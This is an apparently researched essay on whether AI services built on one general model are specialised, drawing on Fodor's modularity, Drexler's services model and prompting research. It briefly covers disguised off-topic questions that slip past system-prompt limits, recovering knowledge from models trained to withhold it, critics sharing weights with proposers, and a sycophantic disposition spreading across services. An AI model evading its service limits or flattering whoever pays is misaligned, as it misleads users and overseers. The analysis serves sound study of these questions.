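# Domain specificity of AI services built on one general model

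## General models, AI services and Fodor's modules

An AI service is a system that a company or public body offers for one bounded kind of task, such as drafting contracts, booking appointments or reviewing code. Many of these services are built on the same large model, which a developer trains on broad data, mostly text, and other firms adapt to their own line of work with written instructions or a little further training. Researchers call such a model a foundation model or a general model. This raises the question of whether the services are specialised in any deep sense or only in how they are presented. Philosophers of mind had terms for such questions long before the technology existed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor supplied most of them in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), where he asked what would make one part of a mind a separate, special-purpose system, which he called a module.

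A software firm might sell two services, a clinic scheduler and a tax adviser. Patients write to the scheduler to book, move or cancel appointments, and it reads the clinic's calendar and offers them times. The tax adviser answers questions from self-employed people about deductions, deadlines and forms. The services have different names, customers and prices. A patient who asks the scheduler whether a hearing aid is tax-deductible will probably get a polite refusal and a suggestion to ring an accountant. Yet the firm built both services from one general model, which is therefore the base model of each.

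### What the two services share

A language model is a list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Large models have many billions of weights. To produce text, a computer splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, and combines these with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer, to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training sets the weights. The computer compares the model's prediction with the actual next token in a training text, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, arithmetic, medicine or tax law is stored in the weights, which ordinarily don't change while customers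 use the model.

The simplest way to build two services on one model is to leave the weights unchanged and write a system prompt for each service. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's input to set the model's role and limits. A clinic scheduler's prompt might tell the model to book appointments, allow forty minutes for new patients, give no medical advice and decline other subjects. A tax adviser's prompt might name the country and the tax year and ask for references to official guidance. The model receives the system prompt and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens and processes all of it with the same weights, so a single copy of the weights can answer a patient and a taxpayer at the same time. The services differ only in their system prompts and the software around the model, such as the scheduler's link to a calendar.

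Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the already trained model further on a smaller, usually narrower, set of data. The firm might collect five thousand tax questions, with answers that accountants have checked, and train the model on those. Every weight may change, and the firm ends up with a second complete set that began as an exact copy of the first. If it does the same for the scheduler with booking conversations, the two services no longer run on the same weights. They have a common starting point, but one has to measure how much else they still have in common.

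Many firms take a cheaper route, the LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). An adapter is a small set of added weights, which the firm trains while the original weights stay fixed. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one of these, *W*, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes about 16.8 million numbers. Training leaves *W* untouched and learns two thin matrices instead: *B*, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A*, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with

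*W* + *BA*

where it used to compute with *W*. The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so the sum is well defined, but *B* and *A* together hold only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the count in *W*. The firm can keep one copy of the big matrices in memory and swap a tax adapter for a scheduling adapter between one request and the next.

A customer who uses the tax adviser cannot easily tell whether it relies on a prompt, an adapter or a separately tuned copy of the model.

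### Drexler's services, and what he did not expect

The best-known account of a world full of AI services is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes a different arrangement from services built on one general model. Drexler argued against picturing very advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals, and called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services.

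In this argument, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Each capability of an AI built to be useful corresponds to a service it could provide. General intelligence is the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so general AI is one more service, that of developing new services, and it need not be housed in an all-purpose agent. Drexler described this general capacity as a "pool of functionality" that many development services provide together. Some interpret a client's request, while others propose designs, build and test systems, monitor them in use and upgrade them. A large enough collection of services could perform practically every task at above human level without any single component that does everything.

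Two ideas in Drexler's report are harder to reconcile now than they were in 2019. The first is a software engineering principle that what a component does can be separated from how it works inside. A programmer who calls a translation service needs to know what goes in and what comes out, and the supplier can replace the machinery without notice. By that standard, the clinic scheduler and the tax adviser are two services, however they are implemented. The second is Drexler's expectation that services as different as translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy would or readily could run as "substantially distinct computational systems", each of which would call on narrower services.

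Drexler's view allowed each system to have knowledge from outside its task. A translation program might translate better with some knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job would still be to translate. Keeping the systems separate did matter to his case for safety. A stable product with one purpose is easier to test thoroughly before release, and Drexler relied on diverse, competing providers, with some systems as proposers and others as critics, to keep any of them from going badly wrong unnoticed. This safeguard is less reassuring when the critic and the proposer run on the same weights.

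The report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general language model. When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, he stood by the services model but was surprised that a single general technology was translating, summarising, holding conversations, answering medical questions and writing code. He had expected specialised services to run on specialised systems. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because a general model already has the broad abilities. Developers still specialise these models through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through reward) and prompts, because the specialised versions perform better, cost less and behave more reliably.

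In 2019 he argued that an all-purpose agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services that did the same work. By 2023 he thought language models had weakened this argument considerably, if not fatally, because a single system could evidently perform a wide range of functions.

The principle is right about roles, since a clinic would rather hire a receptionist who already speaks the language than one who must learn it on the job. A general model can likewise fill a scheduler's role easily, but that doesn't settle whether the result is a specialised system or the same general model assigned to scheduling.

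The services picture has held up well as a forecast of how people would encounter powerful AI. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with having sensed, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter a growing number of capable services rather than one inscrutable, independent agent. The forecast was less accurate about what would underlie those services.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, addressed this weakness in Drexler's account, the omission of foundation models. The essay interpreted him as expecting developers to train a new model from scratch for each task, using only as much computing power as the task required, though it allowed that he might not have meant this. That approach was tolerable when training runs were tiny, as most were in 2018, but it is hopelessly wasteful when an adequate model takes around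 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Suppose, as an invented example, that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion from scratch and $1.009 trillion with the general model.

In this account, specialisation survives because of running costs, rather than for Drexler's reason. A big general model is expensive to run, so a firm that has tuned one for translation will want to compress it as far as it can while keeping the translations acceptable. A chief executive's job may require a model that is as general as possible. The pressure to specialise therefore varies by task.

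The essay's more lasting point is that if most important AI systems are modified versions of a few base models, a fault in one base model may reappear in products across the economy. The essay also gives one offsetting advantage, that a small number of developers is easier to control than a large one. Experiments have to test whether modified versions do inherit faults in this way. If they do, the clinic's scheduler and the accountant's adviser could fail in the same way for the same reason, which would be unlikely if the two programs had nothing in common.

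Readers of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagreed in the comments about how to count AIs. One commenter argued that the millions of running copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, were only a handful of AIs in the sense that matters, because the copies had the same memories and nearly the same values. The essay's author replied that a prompt can change the values a copy displays, that GPT-4 behaved like a bounded service and showed no sign of coordinating with itself, and that modularity might return as firms specialised their models. Human labour is still modular even though human assistants can do most things.

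That is true of labour, which is modular when the jobs are separate. But the argument changes subject here, because whether the worker is modular depends on what goes on inside the worker.

### Fodor's modules

Fodor was concerned with this second kind of modularity. He wanted to rehabilitate faculty psychology, the old view that the mind contains many fundamentally different mechanisms whose interaction produces behaviour. His terms apply to computers more readily than most of psychology does, because he took thinking to be computation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that thinking operates on mental representations that are structured much like sentences and physically realised in the brain.

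In *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1985) likened a module to a special-purpose computer with a proprietary database. A module can use only the information in that database and the current input from the senses, even when other parts of the mind hold information that would help. His favourite evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads that point inwards and the other has arrowheads that point outwards. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them and is certain that they match, because vision does not use that knowledge.

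Fodor thought that psychologists had missed this because they confused two ways of being smart: making inferences and drawing on what one believes. A reflex does neither. You blink when someone jabs a finger at your eye, even if you believe the person is a trusted friend. Choosing a chess move involves inference and can draw on any number of beliefs. Perception, he argued, is a mixed case. Recognizing a chair from a pattern of light takes a good deal of inference, but that inference can't use most of what the perceiver knows. A system can therefore make sophisticated inferences while drawing on little of its other knowledge.

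The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives the nine features of a module in Fodor's original order:

1. Domain specificity: it handles only a restricted range of questions or inputs.
2. Mandatory operation: the right stimulus sets it going, like it or not. A native speaker cannot hear English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: the person is aware of its results and not of the steps that led to them.
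4. Fast processing: roughly half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: it cannot draw on information stored outside itself while it works.
6. Shallow outputs: it delivers cheap, fairly general descriptions, on the level of "dog" or "chair" and well short of "proton".
7. Fixed neural architecture: particular circuits in the brain do this work and no other.
8. Characteristic breakdown: damage can remove the one ability and spare the rest, as when someone loses the power to recognise faces.
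9. Characteristic development: it matures in a set order and at a set pace, as a first language does.

A system is a module if it has most of Fodor's nine features to an appreciable degree, so modularity comes in degrees. Some features matter more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats encapsulation as close to essential and as part of the explanation for several of the others. A system that consults less information has less to process, so it tends to be fast and its outputs tend to take little computation to produce.

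Fodor's modules were the mind's input systems, the mechanisms of perception and language that turn what reaches the senses into a description of the world. He argued that the central systems, which use those descriptions to decide what to believe and what to do, are not modular.

Fodor's argument is based on how people form beliefs. He called this process "isotropic" because evidence for a belief can come from anywhere. Botany might bear on astronomy, for example, if someone could find the connection. He also called it "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because whether a hypothesis is accepted depends on how simple the whole body of belief would be with it and how much one would have to give up to accept it. A module cannot reach most of what a person knows, so it cannot form beliefs in this way. Fodor thought the same was true of problem-solving, which he described as slow, deep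 and dependent on information from subjects that look unrelated.

Both halves of the theory have critics, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers in detail. Some doubt that even perception is encapsulated. People who see one flash of light while hearing two beeps report two flashes, which would be odd if vision used only visual data. Others, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers and a number of evolutionary psychologists, hold that the whole mind is modular, including reasoning. Carruthers, however, relaxes encapsulation so that a module may use some outside information but not all of it, and he drops several other features from the list. Central systems are then modular only in a weaker sense, which leaves Fodor's claim that they are not modular in his own sense largely unaffected.

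The scheduler and the tax adviser do work that Fodor assigned to central systems, although their names suggest one module for appointments and another for tax. Fitting a patient's request to a calendar and a set of clinic rules is reasoning, and so is working out whether a spare room counts as an office. On Fodor's account, a bookkeeper who also answers the clinic's telephone would not need a separate module for each job.

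A separate task is poor evidence of a separate mechanism, and two people can agree on everything a mind can do while disagreeing about which mechanisms it has. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Modularity* notes that the older tradition credited people with many more capacities, such as playing chess and balancing a chequebook, than faculties. In Fodor's plainer example, the ability to add 1 and 1 is one capacity, the ability to add 1 and 2 is another, and so on without end, but a single mathematical faculty presumably underlies them all.

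Engineers don't have to copy the human arrangement. A scheduling program containing only a calendar and a few rules would be about as encapsulated as anything in Fodor's book, and firms have sold such programs for decades. To the patient, a scheduler built on a general model does the same job. Drexler counts by job, so the scheduler and the tax adviser are two systems. Fodor counts by the mechanism and what it can draw on while it works. This leaves open whether a firm that uses one general model to book appointments in one window and explain deductions in another has made two specialised systems or given one general system two jobs.

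## What domain specificity means and how to test a service for it

Whether a firm has made two specialised systems or given one system two jobs depends partly on what "specialised" means. Fodor put domain specificity first among his nine features of modular systems. In *The Modularity of Mind*, he wrote that it concerns "the range of questions for which a device provides answers" or, in other words, "the range of inputs for which it computes analyses" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

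He seems to have meant the same thing by both wordings, and they are nearly equivalent for the systems he had in mind. A mechanism for recognising faces can analyse a face and report whose it is, but it can do neither with a teapot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the narrower the range of inputs a system can process, the narrower the range of problems it can solve. This holds as long as a system answers whatever it can analyse, and AI services often don't.

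The model could hardly refer the hearing-aid patient's question about deductions to an accountant without processing it enough to identify it as a tax question. The scheduler therefore answers a narrow range of questions but analyses a range of inputs about as broad as written language.

Conversely, a service can accept only one kind of input and still answer questions in many domains. A program that accepted only till receipts, for example, might work out what a household eats, how much sales tax it paid last year and which side of town its members were on at noon. Those questions span nutrition, tax and geography.

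The word "provides" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to what a service does or to what it is able to do. A bank clerk whose employer forbids her to give investment advice provides none, even though she may be good at it. The problem doesn't arise for face recognition, because no instruction will get the visual system to do anything else. But an instruction may be all that keeps a service on its subject, and then the questions it answers today are a poor guide to those it could answer under different instructions.

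### What a system may consult

Fodor distinguished domain specificity from informational encapsulation, which concerns the stored information a system can use while it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that information a system looks up during processing does not count as part of its input. If it did, every system would be encapsulated, since each would by definition use only its inputs. Carruthers, in *Moderately massive modularity*, agrees that encapsulation concerns the database a module uses to process its inputs, not which inputs it accepts. A system could draw on everything the person believes, have no database at all, or fall somewhere in between.

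Domain specificity and encapsulation can each occur without the other. A juror has to answer only whether the defendant is guilty, but she may use everything she knows about kitchens, trains and the way people lie. Her task is domain-specific, but her reasoning isn't encapsulated. A toy fortune-telling ball is encapsulated but not domain-specific, because it answers yes-or-no questions on any subject without using any information about them.

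So the tax adviser can be domain specific even though its base model also knows chemistry. It could use the chemistry to decide whether a potter's glazes count as materials, and still answer only tax questions. But it would then be unencapsulated, and since encapsulation is the feature Fodor cared about most, a service can meet his definition of domain specificity and still be a poor example of a module.

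Finding out what information a system uses takes an experiment. Psychologists vary the context around a stimulus and measure whether people's judgements change. Fodor accepted that context has a large effect when the stimulus is blurred or noisy, but thought such conditions unnatural. Massaro (1986), who reviewed Fodor's book for the *American Journal of Psychology*, replied that if the mind handled clear and degraded input by different mechanisms, the results should show a break between the two. Experiments that varied the degree of ambiguity had found no such break. People combined context and signal at every level, and whichever was less ambiguous had more influence. One could test the tax adviser the same way, by holding a tax question fixed, adding or removing a fact from outside tax, and recording how much the answer changes.

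Language models blur the distinction between input and consulted information, because everything reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Whether to call the system prompt or a fetched document one or the other is partly a matter of choice. The knowledge in the weights is easier to classify, because it is there before any customer sends a message.

### Whether a separate subject needs a separate mechanism

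Tax and appointments are different subjects, but the systems that deal with them need not be different. Fodor approached the inference from different subjects to different systems through two older theories of the mind, which he called horizontal and vertical.

On the horizontal theory, the mind has general-purpose faculties, such as memory, attention and judgement, that work on every subject. People use the same judgement to distinguish a tort from a misdemeanour as they do to distinguish weight from mass. Fodor found an early version of the theory in Plato, who compared memory to a single birdcage holding all of a person's knowledge. Where an item sits in a horizontal memory may depend on its age or how often the person has rehearsed it, but not on its subject.

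The vertical theory goes back to Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828), the founder of phrenology. Gall denied that there is a general faculty of memory or judgement. In his view, a musician's memory for music and judgement of melody share little except their names with a mathematician's memory and judgement. His favourite comparisons were with animals, such as a bird, which doesn't use one general intellect both to sing and to build nests. Fodor thought that history had treated Gall unfairly, and he classed his own modules as a kind of vertical faculty.

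Fodor separated a truism in the vertical theory from a claim that could be false. If music differs from mathematics, then by definition musical talent differs from mathematical talent. Gall also held that different mechanisms produce the two talents, which only evidence can show. Similarly, the fact that tax is a separate subject shows that talent for tax differs from other talents, but not that the tax adviser must be a separate system.

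Uneven performance doesn't prove that a service is domain specific either. Gall reasoned that if memory were a single faculty, a person who was good at remembering one sort of thing should be good at remembering every sort. Fodor replied that a single faculty may be strong in one use and weak in another. Top chess players, for example, remember the positions of chess pieces better than they remember other things, but this advantage disappears when the positions make no sense. They therefore seem to be remembering what they understand rather than using a special chess memory. An AI tax adviser that scores much better on tax than on cooking may likewise be a general mechanism with more information about tax.

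Fodor's sign of a horizontal mechanism was that it takes part in unrelated tasks, such as identifying wildflowers and balancing a chequebook. He also argued that a special stock of knowledge doesn't imply a special mechanism for using it. Even if people were born knowing the axioms of arithmetic, their arithmetical reasoning might share its resources with legal reasoning, aesthetic reasoning or filling in an income tax form. Likewise, a firm that trains its model on five thousand tax questions doesn't necessarily give it a special mechanism for answering them.

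Gall's faculties were also autonomous, meaning that they shared no general resources and so did not compete for any. Fodor remarked that Gall would have found it significant that most people can count and chew gum at the same time. This kind of evidence is much weaker for software, because two services can run on identical weights without slowing each other down if the firm has rented enough chips.

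Fodor argued that the more eccentric a subject matter is, the more plausible it is that a special-purpose mechanism handles it. As Massaro relates, his example compared seeing cows with understanding sentences. One might recognise a cow by how closely it resembles a typical cow. Sentences seemed to him much more eccentric. To understand one, a listener has to apply a theory of the language, and comparing the sentence with a typical one would not help.

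Massaro was not persuaded that sentences were so different. English speakers who hear "the horse the cow kicked" or "kicked the horse the cow" generally take the cow to be the one that kicked. They would do so if they compared each string with the usual English order of subject, verb, object, because "the cow kicked" matches the subject and verb in the first string and "kicked the horse" matches the verb and object in the second. Massaro allowed that someone who believes in modules might explain the answers equally well. He put more weight on the fact that a single mathematical model could describe how people classify crockery, sentences, speech sounds, printed letters and other people.

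A general procedure may be able to handle a subject that seems to need a special one, as Massaro's example shows. Tax law is clearly eccentric, so on Fodor's reasoning it would be reasonable to guess that it has a special mechanism, but that guess could be wrong.

### Inputs, outputs and functions

Later writers have changed Fodor's definition. Some define a system's domain as the range of inputs that activate it, a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Carruthers and the philosopher Richard Samuels. On that reading, a mechanism that only speech can activate is specific to speech, whatever information it then uses. Any text can activate a language model, so the scheduler and the tax adviser have the same enormous domain unless other software filters the messages first.

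Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Making sense of domain specificity*, define the term more broadly. For them a domain is a subject matter seen in a particular way, so two systems can deal with the same things and have different domains. A scheduler treats a physiotherapy session as forty minutes on Tuesday, while a tax adviser treats it as a possible expense. A mechanism can be domain-specific because of its inputs, processing or outputs. Standard examples are specific in all three ways, but they think any one is enough. They cite a mechanism that the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed for detecting cheats. Its inputs might concern money, school places or a borrowed car, but its processing is suited to one question, whether somebody is entitled to a benefit.

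On this account, the size of a subject doesn't affect domain specificity. A mechanism that learns only about tools is exactly as domain-specific as one that learns only about physical objects, although every tool is a physical object. A mechanism is general if it deals with many different subjects and treats each as a separate subject. The length of tax law therefore doesn't make a tax adviser general. A base model that handles tax, recipes and Python without confusing them is fully general.

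Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define modules by functional specialisation, that is, by what a mechanism is for. They treat encapsulation and automatic operation as features that a particular module may or may not have. A specialised mechanism will also be domain-specific, because it can process only information of the right type. They argue that its domain is defined by the form of the information rather than its subject matter, because a brain system has no way to select inputs by meaning. For instance, a system for judging how many things are present accepts only representations that an earlier process has already divided into separate objects.

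They also distinguish the information a mechanism can access from the information it can process. A mechanism that estimates how often events happen might have access to information throughout the mind but be able to process only information expressed as frequencies.

On this reading, the services have a weak claim to domain specificity. A language model accepts sequences of tokens, and a question about tax deductions has the same form as a request for a Tuesday appointment. The tax adviser and the scheduler have different functions in that the firm sells them for different purposes, but Barrett and Kurzban mean functions that natural selection has built into the mechanism. A firm could also build a purpose into a mechanism, but writing one into a prompt falls well short of that. Whether fine-tuning comes closer is an empirical question.

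Margolis and Laurence separate function from domain, which helps with Fodor's puzzle about a device that carries out one rule of logic: from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q". The device seems specific because it can do only one thing, but also general because P and Q may be about physics or literary theory. On their account, it is specific in function and general in domain. They give general-purpose deep learning networks as an example of mechanisms that are general in both. A system can also be general in function and specific in domain, such as one that learns, classifies, remembers and reasons, but only about food. A good tax adviser would be like this, able to explain, calculate and draft, but only for tax.

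### Two networks inside one model

A general model may not be the single mechanism that the argument has assumed so far. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) suppose that one network is best at one task and a second is best at another. An engineer could place them side by side in a larger network, with a mechanism that recognises each type of input and sends it to the right part. Modern networks may be large enough to hold both and keep them completely separate.

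A single layer shows how this could work. Let *W*₁ be the matrix of weights that deals with appointments and *W*₂ the one that deals with tax. Put *W*₁ in the top left corner of a bigger matrix *W*, put *W*₂ in the bottom right corner, and fill the other two corners with zeros. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the parts of the input that concern appointments and tax, then

*W*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (*W*₁*x*₁, *W*₂*x*₂)

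Changing *x*₂ or *W*₂ cannot affect the part of the result that concerns appointments. The model stores a single matrix, but that matrix works as two completely separate mechanisms.

A single model may therefore contain more than one mechanism. Chemla and Nefdt concede that such considerations "unfortunately trivialize the notion of modularity". If any large network might contain separate parts, the claim that a model is modular risks being compatible with everything it does. They see very little that could currently rule out such separation. They add that the difficulty is much the same with people, since neither behaviour nor anatomy easily shows whether a brain has modules.

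The possibility is real, but it supports neither side until someone checks. Fodor similarly observed that two computers that give the same outputs for the same inputs may be built differently, and that nobody can tell from the outside. Researchers with access to a network's weights should be able to tell, because they can read every weight and switch parts of the network off, a technique called ablation. This gives them an advantage over anyone who studies brains. The claim stops being trivial when it is about how much the tax ability suffers after researchers disable the weights most important for scheduling.

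There is a second reason the objection helps the services less than it seems to. Suppose a general model did contain one sub-network for tax and another for appointments. The scheduler and the tax adviser each run on the whole model, so each would contain both sub-networks. The base model would then be modular in a fairly strong sense, but each service built on it would be as broad as before. To make the model's parts correspond to the products, the firm would have to remove or disconnect the sub-network that each product doesn't need.

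### Levels of description

The whole dispute about modules may also rest on a misunderstanding. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, compare it to Abbott and Costello's "Who's on First?" routine, in which one man mistakes a baseball player's name for a question. They describe the mind at three levels. At the intentional level there is a person who believes, wants and decides. At the functional level there are only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and at the implementational level there is physical matter. For example, a patient complains of searing back pain, the doctor explains that a nerve that relays pain signals is misfiring, and the prescription reduces the swelling that pinches the nerve. All three descriptions are correct, but people misunderstand each other when they mix the levels.

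They argue that Fodor worked at the intentional level without saying so. His notion of encapsulation presupposes a central place where everything the organism knows comes together. There is no such place at the functional level, because the supposed centre is itself a set of mechanisms, each with its own limited inputs, so every mechanism is as encapsulated as every other. Domain specificity applies at the functional level better than encapsulation does, because it describes the inputs to which a mechanism responds and doesn't require a central self.

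People often mix these levels when they talk loosely about AI services. "The scheduler doesn't know about tax" can be true as a description of how a character in a conversation behaves but false as a claim about what the weights can compute.

Encapsulation can still be a useful idea under this argument. Pietraszewski and Wertz accept that information in one part of a system may not affect another part, and that this makes sense at the functional level. They object to treating encapsulation as something a mechanism has in itself. The remedy is to state clearly what the system can and cannot access, so that both claims can be checked. For example, the scheduler may have no access to the tax adviser's customer files, because the firm's software never passes them on, but full access to whatever tax law is in the weights.

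According to Pietraszewski and Wertz, Fodor took it for granted that thinking involves many functional parts, and kept the word "module" for a more contentious claim. Some psychologists use the word more loosely, for anything with its own box in a flow chart. The firm's flow chart will certainly have separate boxes for the scheduler and the tax adviser, but that doesn't make either one a module in Fodor's sense.

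### The narrow job and the general worker

A defender of the services may reply that these requirements are too strict, because a role can be narrow even when the person or system filling it has general abilities. A doctor who could also do accounts is still working as a doctor while she sees patients. Similarly, Drexler's translation program draws on history and chemistry but only translates.

Margolis and Laurence give a version of this defence that is more than an analogy. They would count a mechanism as domain-specific if it sat in the mind where only information about faces could reach it, and it therefore produced only representations of faces. Its position would make it domain-specific, even if its method of statistical analysis would work equally well on many sorts of data.

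Some services could meet that standard with no change to the base model. Suppose patients choose an appointment type and a preferred day from menus, and the firm's software passes those choices to the model and accepts only one of the free slots in return. Patients then can't ask a tax question or receive tax advice through the service. But most services have an open text box, where a patient could paste a letter from the tax office or ask for a poem. The mechanism for faces is specific because other information never reaches it, but a scheduler with an open text box receives whatever patients enter and has to rely on the model to keep its responses to scheduling.

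Even in the version with menus, the narrowness comes from how the firm has set up the model. If the firm connects the model to the tax adviser's software instead, it will answer questions about deductions the same day. Margolis and Laurence would presumably accept this, since their mechanism could also have analysed something else if it had been elsewhere. The source of the narrowness may not matter to a customer, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what would happen if the setup failed.

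The defence shows that a service can be domain-specific in the questions it answers, even if its base model has broad knowledge. That may be enough for a buyer who only wants appointments booked. The defence doesn't show whether the limit would hold against a difficult customer, what information shapes the answers, or whether two services would fail together. The doctor example illustrates the last point. If the clinic and the accountancy practice employ different people, one person's misconceptions stay in one office, but a doctor who works at both takes her habits to both. If she tends to agree with whoever is paying her, she will wrongly tell patients that they are healthy and clients that their expenses are deductible.

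A tendency of that kind, which appears across many situations, is a disposition. None of Fodor's nine features covers dispositions, though he distinguished them from abilities when he discussed Gall, whose word "aptitude" covered both talents and inclinations. A person has an aptitude for music only if she is good at it, but an aptitude for murder requires only the urge to kill, "however clumsily" the murderer does it. Fodor confined himself to cognitive abilities. The debate about AI also has to consider inclinations, because a shared inclination is one way a fault in a base model could reappear in products that seem unrelated.

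### Five tests for a service

These distinctions lead to five tests. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the scheduler and the tax adviser in the simplest case, where both have an open text box and run on the same weights with different system prompts.

| Test | Where it comes from | Scheduler and tax adviser |
|---|---|---|
| What does it answer? | Fodor's domain specificity: range of questions | Different in ordinary use; each mostly keeps to its subject |
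| What can it compute? | Fodor's domain specificity: range of inputs | The same for both, and as wide as the base model allows |
| What information does it use? | Fodor's informational encapsulation | Separate calendar and files; all knowledge in the weights in common |
| Can one ability be damaged alone? | Fodor's characteristic breakdown | Unknown until someone experiments on the weights |
| Are its dispositions its own? | The debate about AI | Doubtful, since both start from the same trained tendencies |

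The scheduler is most domain-specific in which requests it answers. This is also what a customer sees and what Drexler's way of counting services favors. The scheduler is no more specific in what it can compute than the tax adviser or any other service built on the same weights.

Fodor's feature concerns dissociation, in which damage to one ability leaves others nearly intact. To test for it here, a researcher would have to damage the model's weights and see whether scheduling fails while tax advice survives. Deleting the scheduler's prompt also stops appointments and leaves tax advice running, but that shows only that the firm keeps its prompts in separate files. If each service has its own fine-tuned copy of the model, the researcher still has to test both abilities within a single copy, because damage to one copy can't affect the other.

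Fine-tuning could change several of the other entries. Training the adviser on tax questions might give it knowledge the scheduler lacks, weaken abilities it no longer uses, or give it habits of its own. It might also do little more than keep the adviser on its subject. The two sets of weights would then have nearly the same abilities, even though billions of their values would differ slightly.

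## What a system prompt restricts

Suppose the scheduler and the tax adviser run on the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Call the scheduler's prompt *s*₁ and the tax adviser's *s*₂, and let *x* be a customer's message and *y* a possible reply. The scheduler draws its reply from

*p*(*y* | *s*₁, *x*)

and the tax adviser draws its reply from

*p*(*y* | *s*₂, *x*)

where the bar means "given". The weights fix the function *p*, so it is the same in both lines, and the firm has changed only what goes into it.

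When the patient asks the scheduler whether a hearing aid is tax-deductible, each layer of the model updates every token's row of numbers with information from the rows before it. The row for "deductible" therefore reflects both the words "hearing aid" and the instruction in *s*₁ to decline other subjects. The prompt makes the model likely to apologize and unlikely to answer the tax question, but the question is still in the sequence and the model still has all its weights.

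To decline the question, the model must still recognise that it is about tax. This takes less knowledge than answering it, and a receptionist could do it without knowing the tax rule. But a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that they could often read information from the internal states of small models that had been trained to withhold it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) uses a related idea, examining a model's internal activity for signs that a request falls outside a service's scope.

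A system prompt can narrow what the scheduler answers, but not what it can compute. The scheduler therefore counts as domain specific under one of Fodor's two wordings but not the other.

### What a prompt can draw out

There is a mathematical account of why a few lines of text can turn a general model into something that looks like a specialist. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from the fact that a model learns from text with many different sources. The best possible predictor of such text would work out which source, or task, it was probably dealing with and predict accordingly:

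*p*(next token | text so far) = Σₜ *p*(next token | text so far, *t*) × *p*(*t* | text so far)

The sum runs over all the tasks *t* in the training data. A prompt is extra text at the start that acts mainly through the last factor, making some tasks more probable than others.

One experiment used coin flips, for which the ideal predictor can be calculated exactly. Small networks were trained on sequences of flips from coins of every possible bias, all equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the ideal predictor gives the next flip a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of coming up heads. A prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads makes it predict heads with probability 21/102, or about 0.21, which is close to what a specialist in a coin that lands heads one time in five would predict. But if the next 100 flips all come up heads, the prediction rises to 121/202, or about 0.60, so the prompt no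 longer keeps the predictor specialized in that coin.

Prompting failed for some targets. When each sequence came from one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, no prompt made the networks predict as well as possible, although both coins had been in the training data. A long run of flips points to one bias, so it can't easily leave both possibilities open. Retraining the weights did work. Genewein and colleagues also argue that prompting cannot teach a substantially new task, and *Skill Neologisms* (2026) states that for a prompt to work, the weights must already contain the circuits that the task needs.

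Developers train language models to give system prompts special weight, so a customer's message doesn't simply outweigh the prompt, as more coin flips would outweigh earlier ones for an ideal predictor. The coin-flip account still explains why the tax prompt works. The firm's few paragraphs don't contain the skill of reading a tax form, so the base model must have had it before anyone wrote them. The scheduler runs on the same weights, so it has the skill too.

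### How well the limit holds

Researchers can measure how far a system prompt narrows a model's answers. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote 21 system prompts, each turning a model into an assistant for one purpose, such as banking, personnel questions or medical scheduling. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and must not do, supplied a stock reply for everything else, and gave examples of good answers and refusals.

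Each assistant then received 50 legitimate questions, which three people had checked, and 3,351 off-topic ones from a standard collection of exam questions, in subjects from anatomy to international law. The off-topic questions came in a plain form and in a form that resembled questions on the assistant's subject. Lei and colleagues ran the whole test on 20 models with publicly available weights, in English, Chinese and Hindi, and a shorter English version on six commercial models.

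The score combines two percentages. Let *A* be the share of legitimate questions that the assistant accepts, and *R* the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions. Then

score = 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*)

The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of legitimate questions accepted and *R*, the average of the refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic questions. It is low whenever either number is low, so an assistant that answers everything scores zero, as does one that refuses everything. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62 per cent of legitimate questions and refused 69.73 per cent of the plain off-topic ones, but only 4.21 per cent of the disguised ones. Its *R* is therefore (69.73 + 4.21)/2 = 36.97, and its score is 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93.

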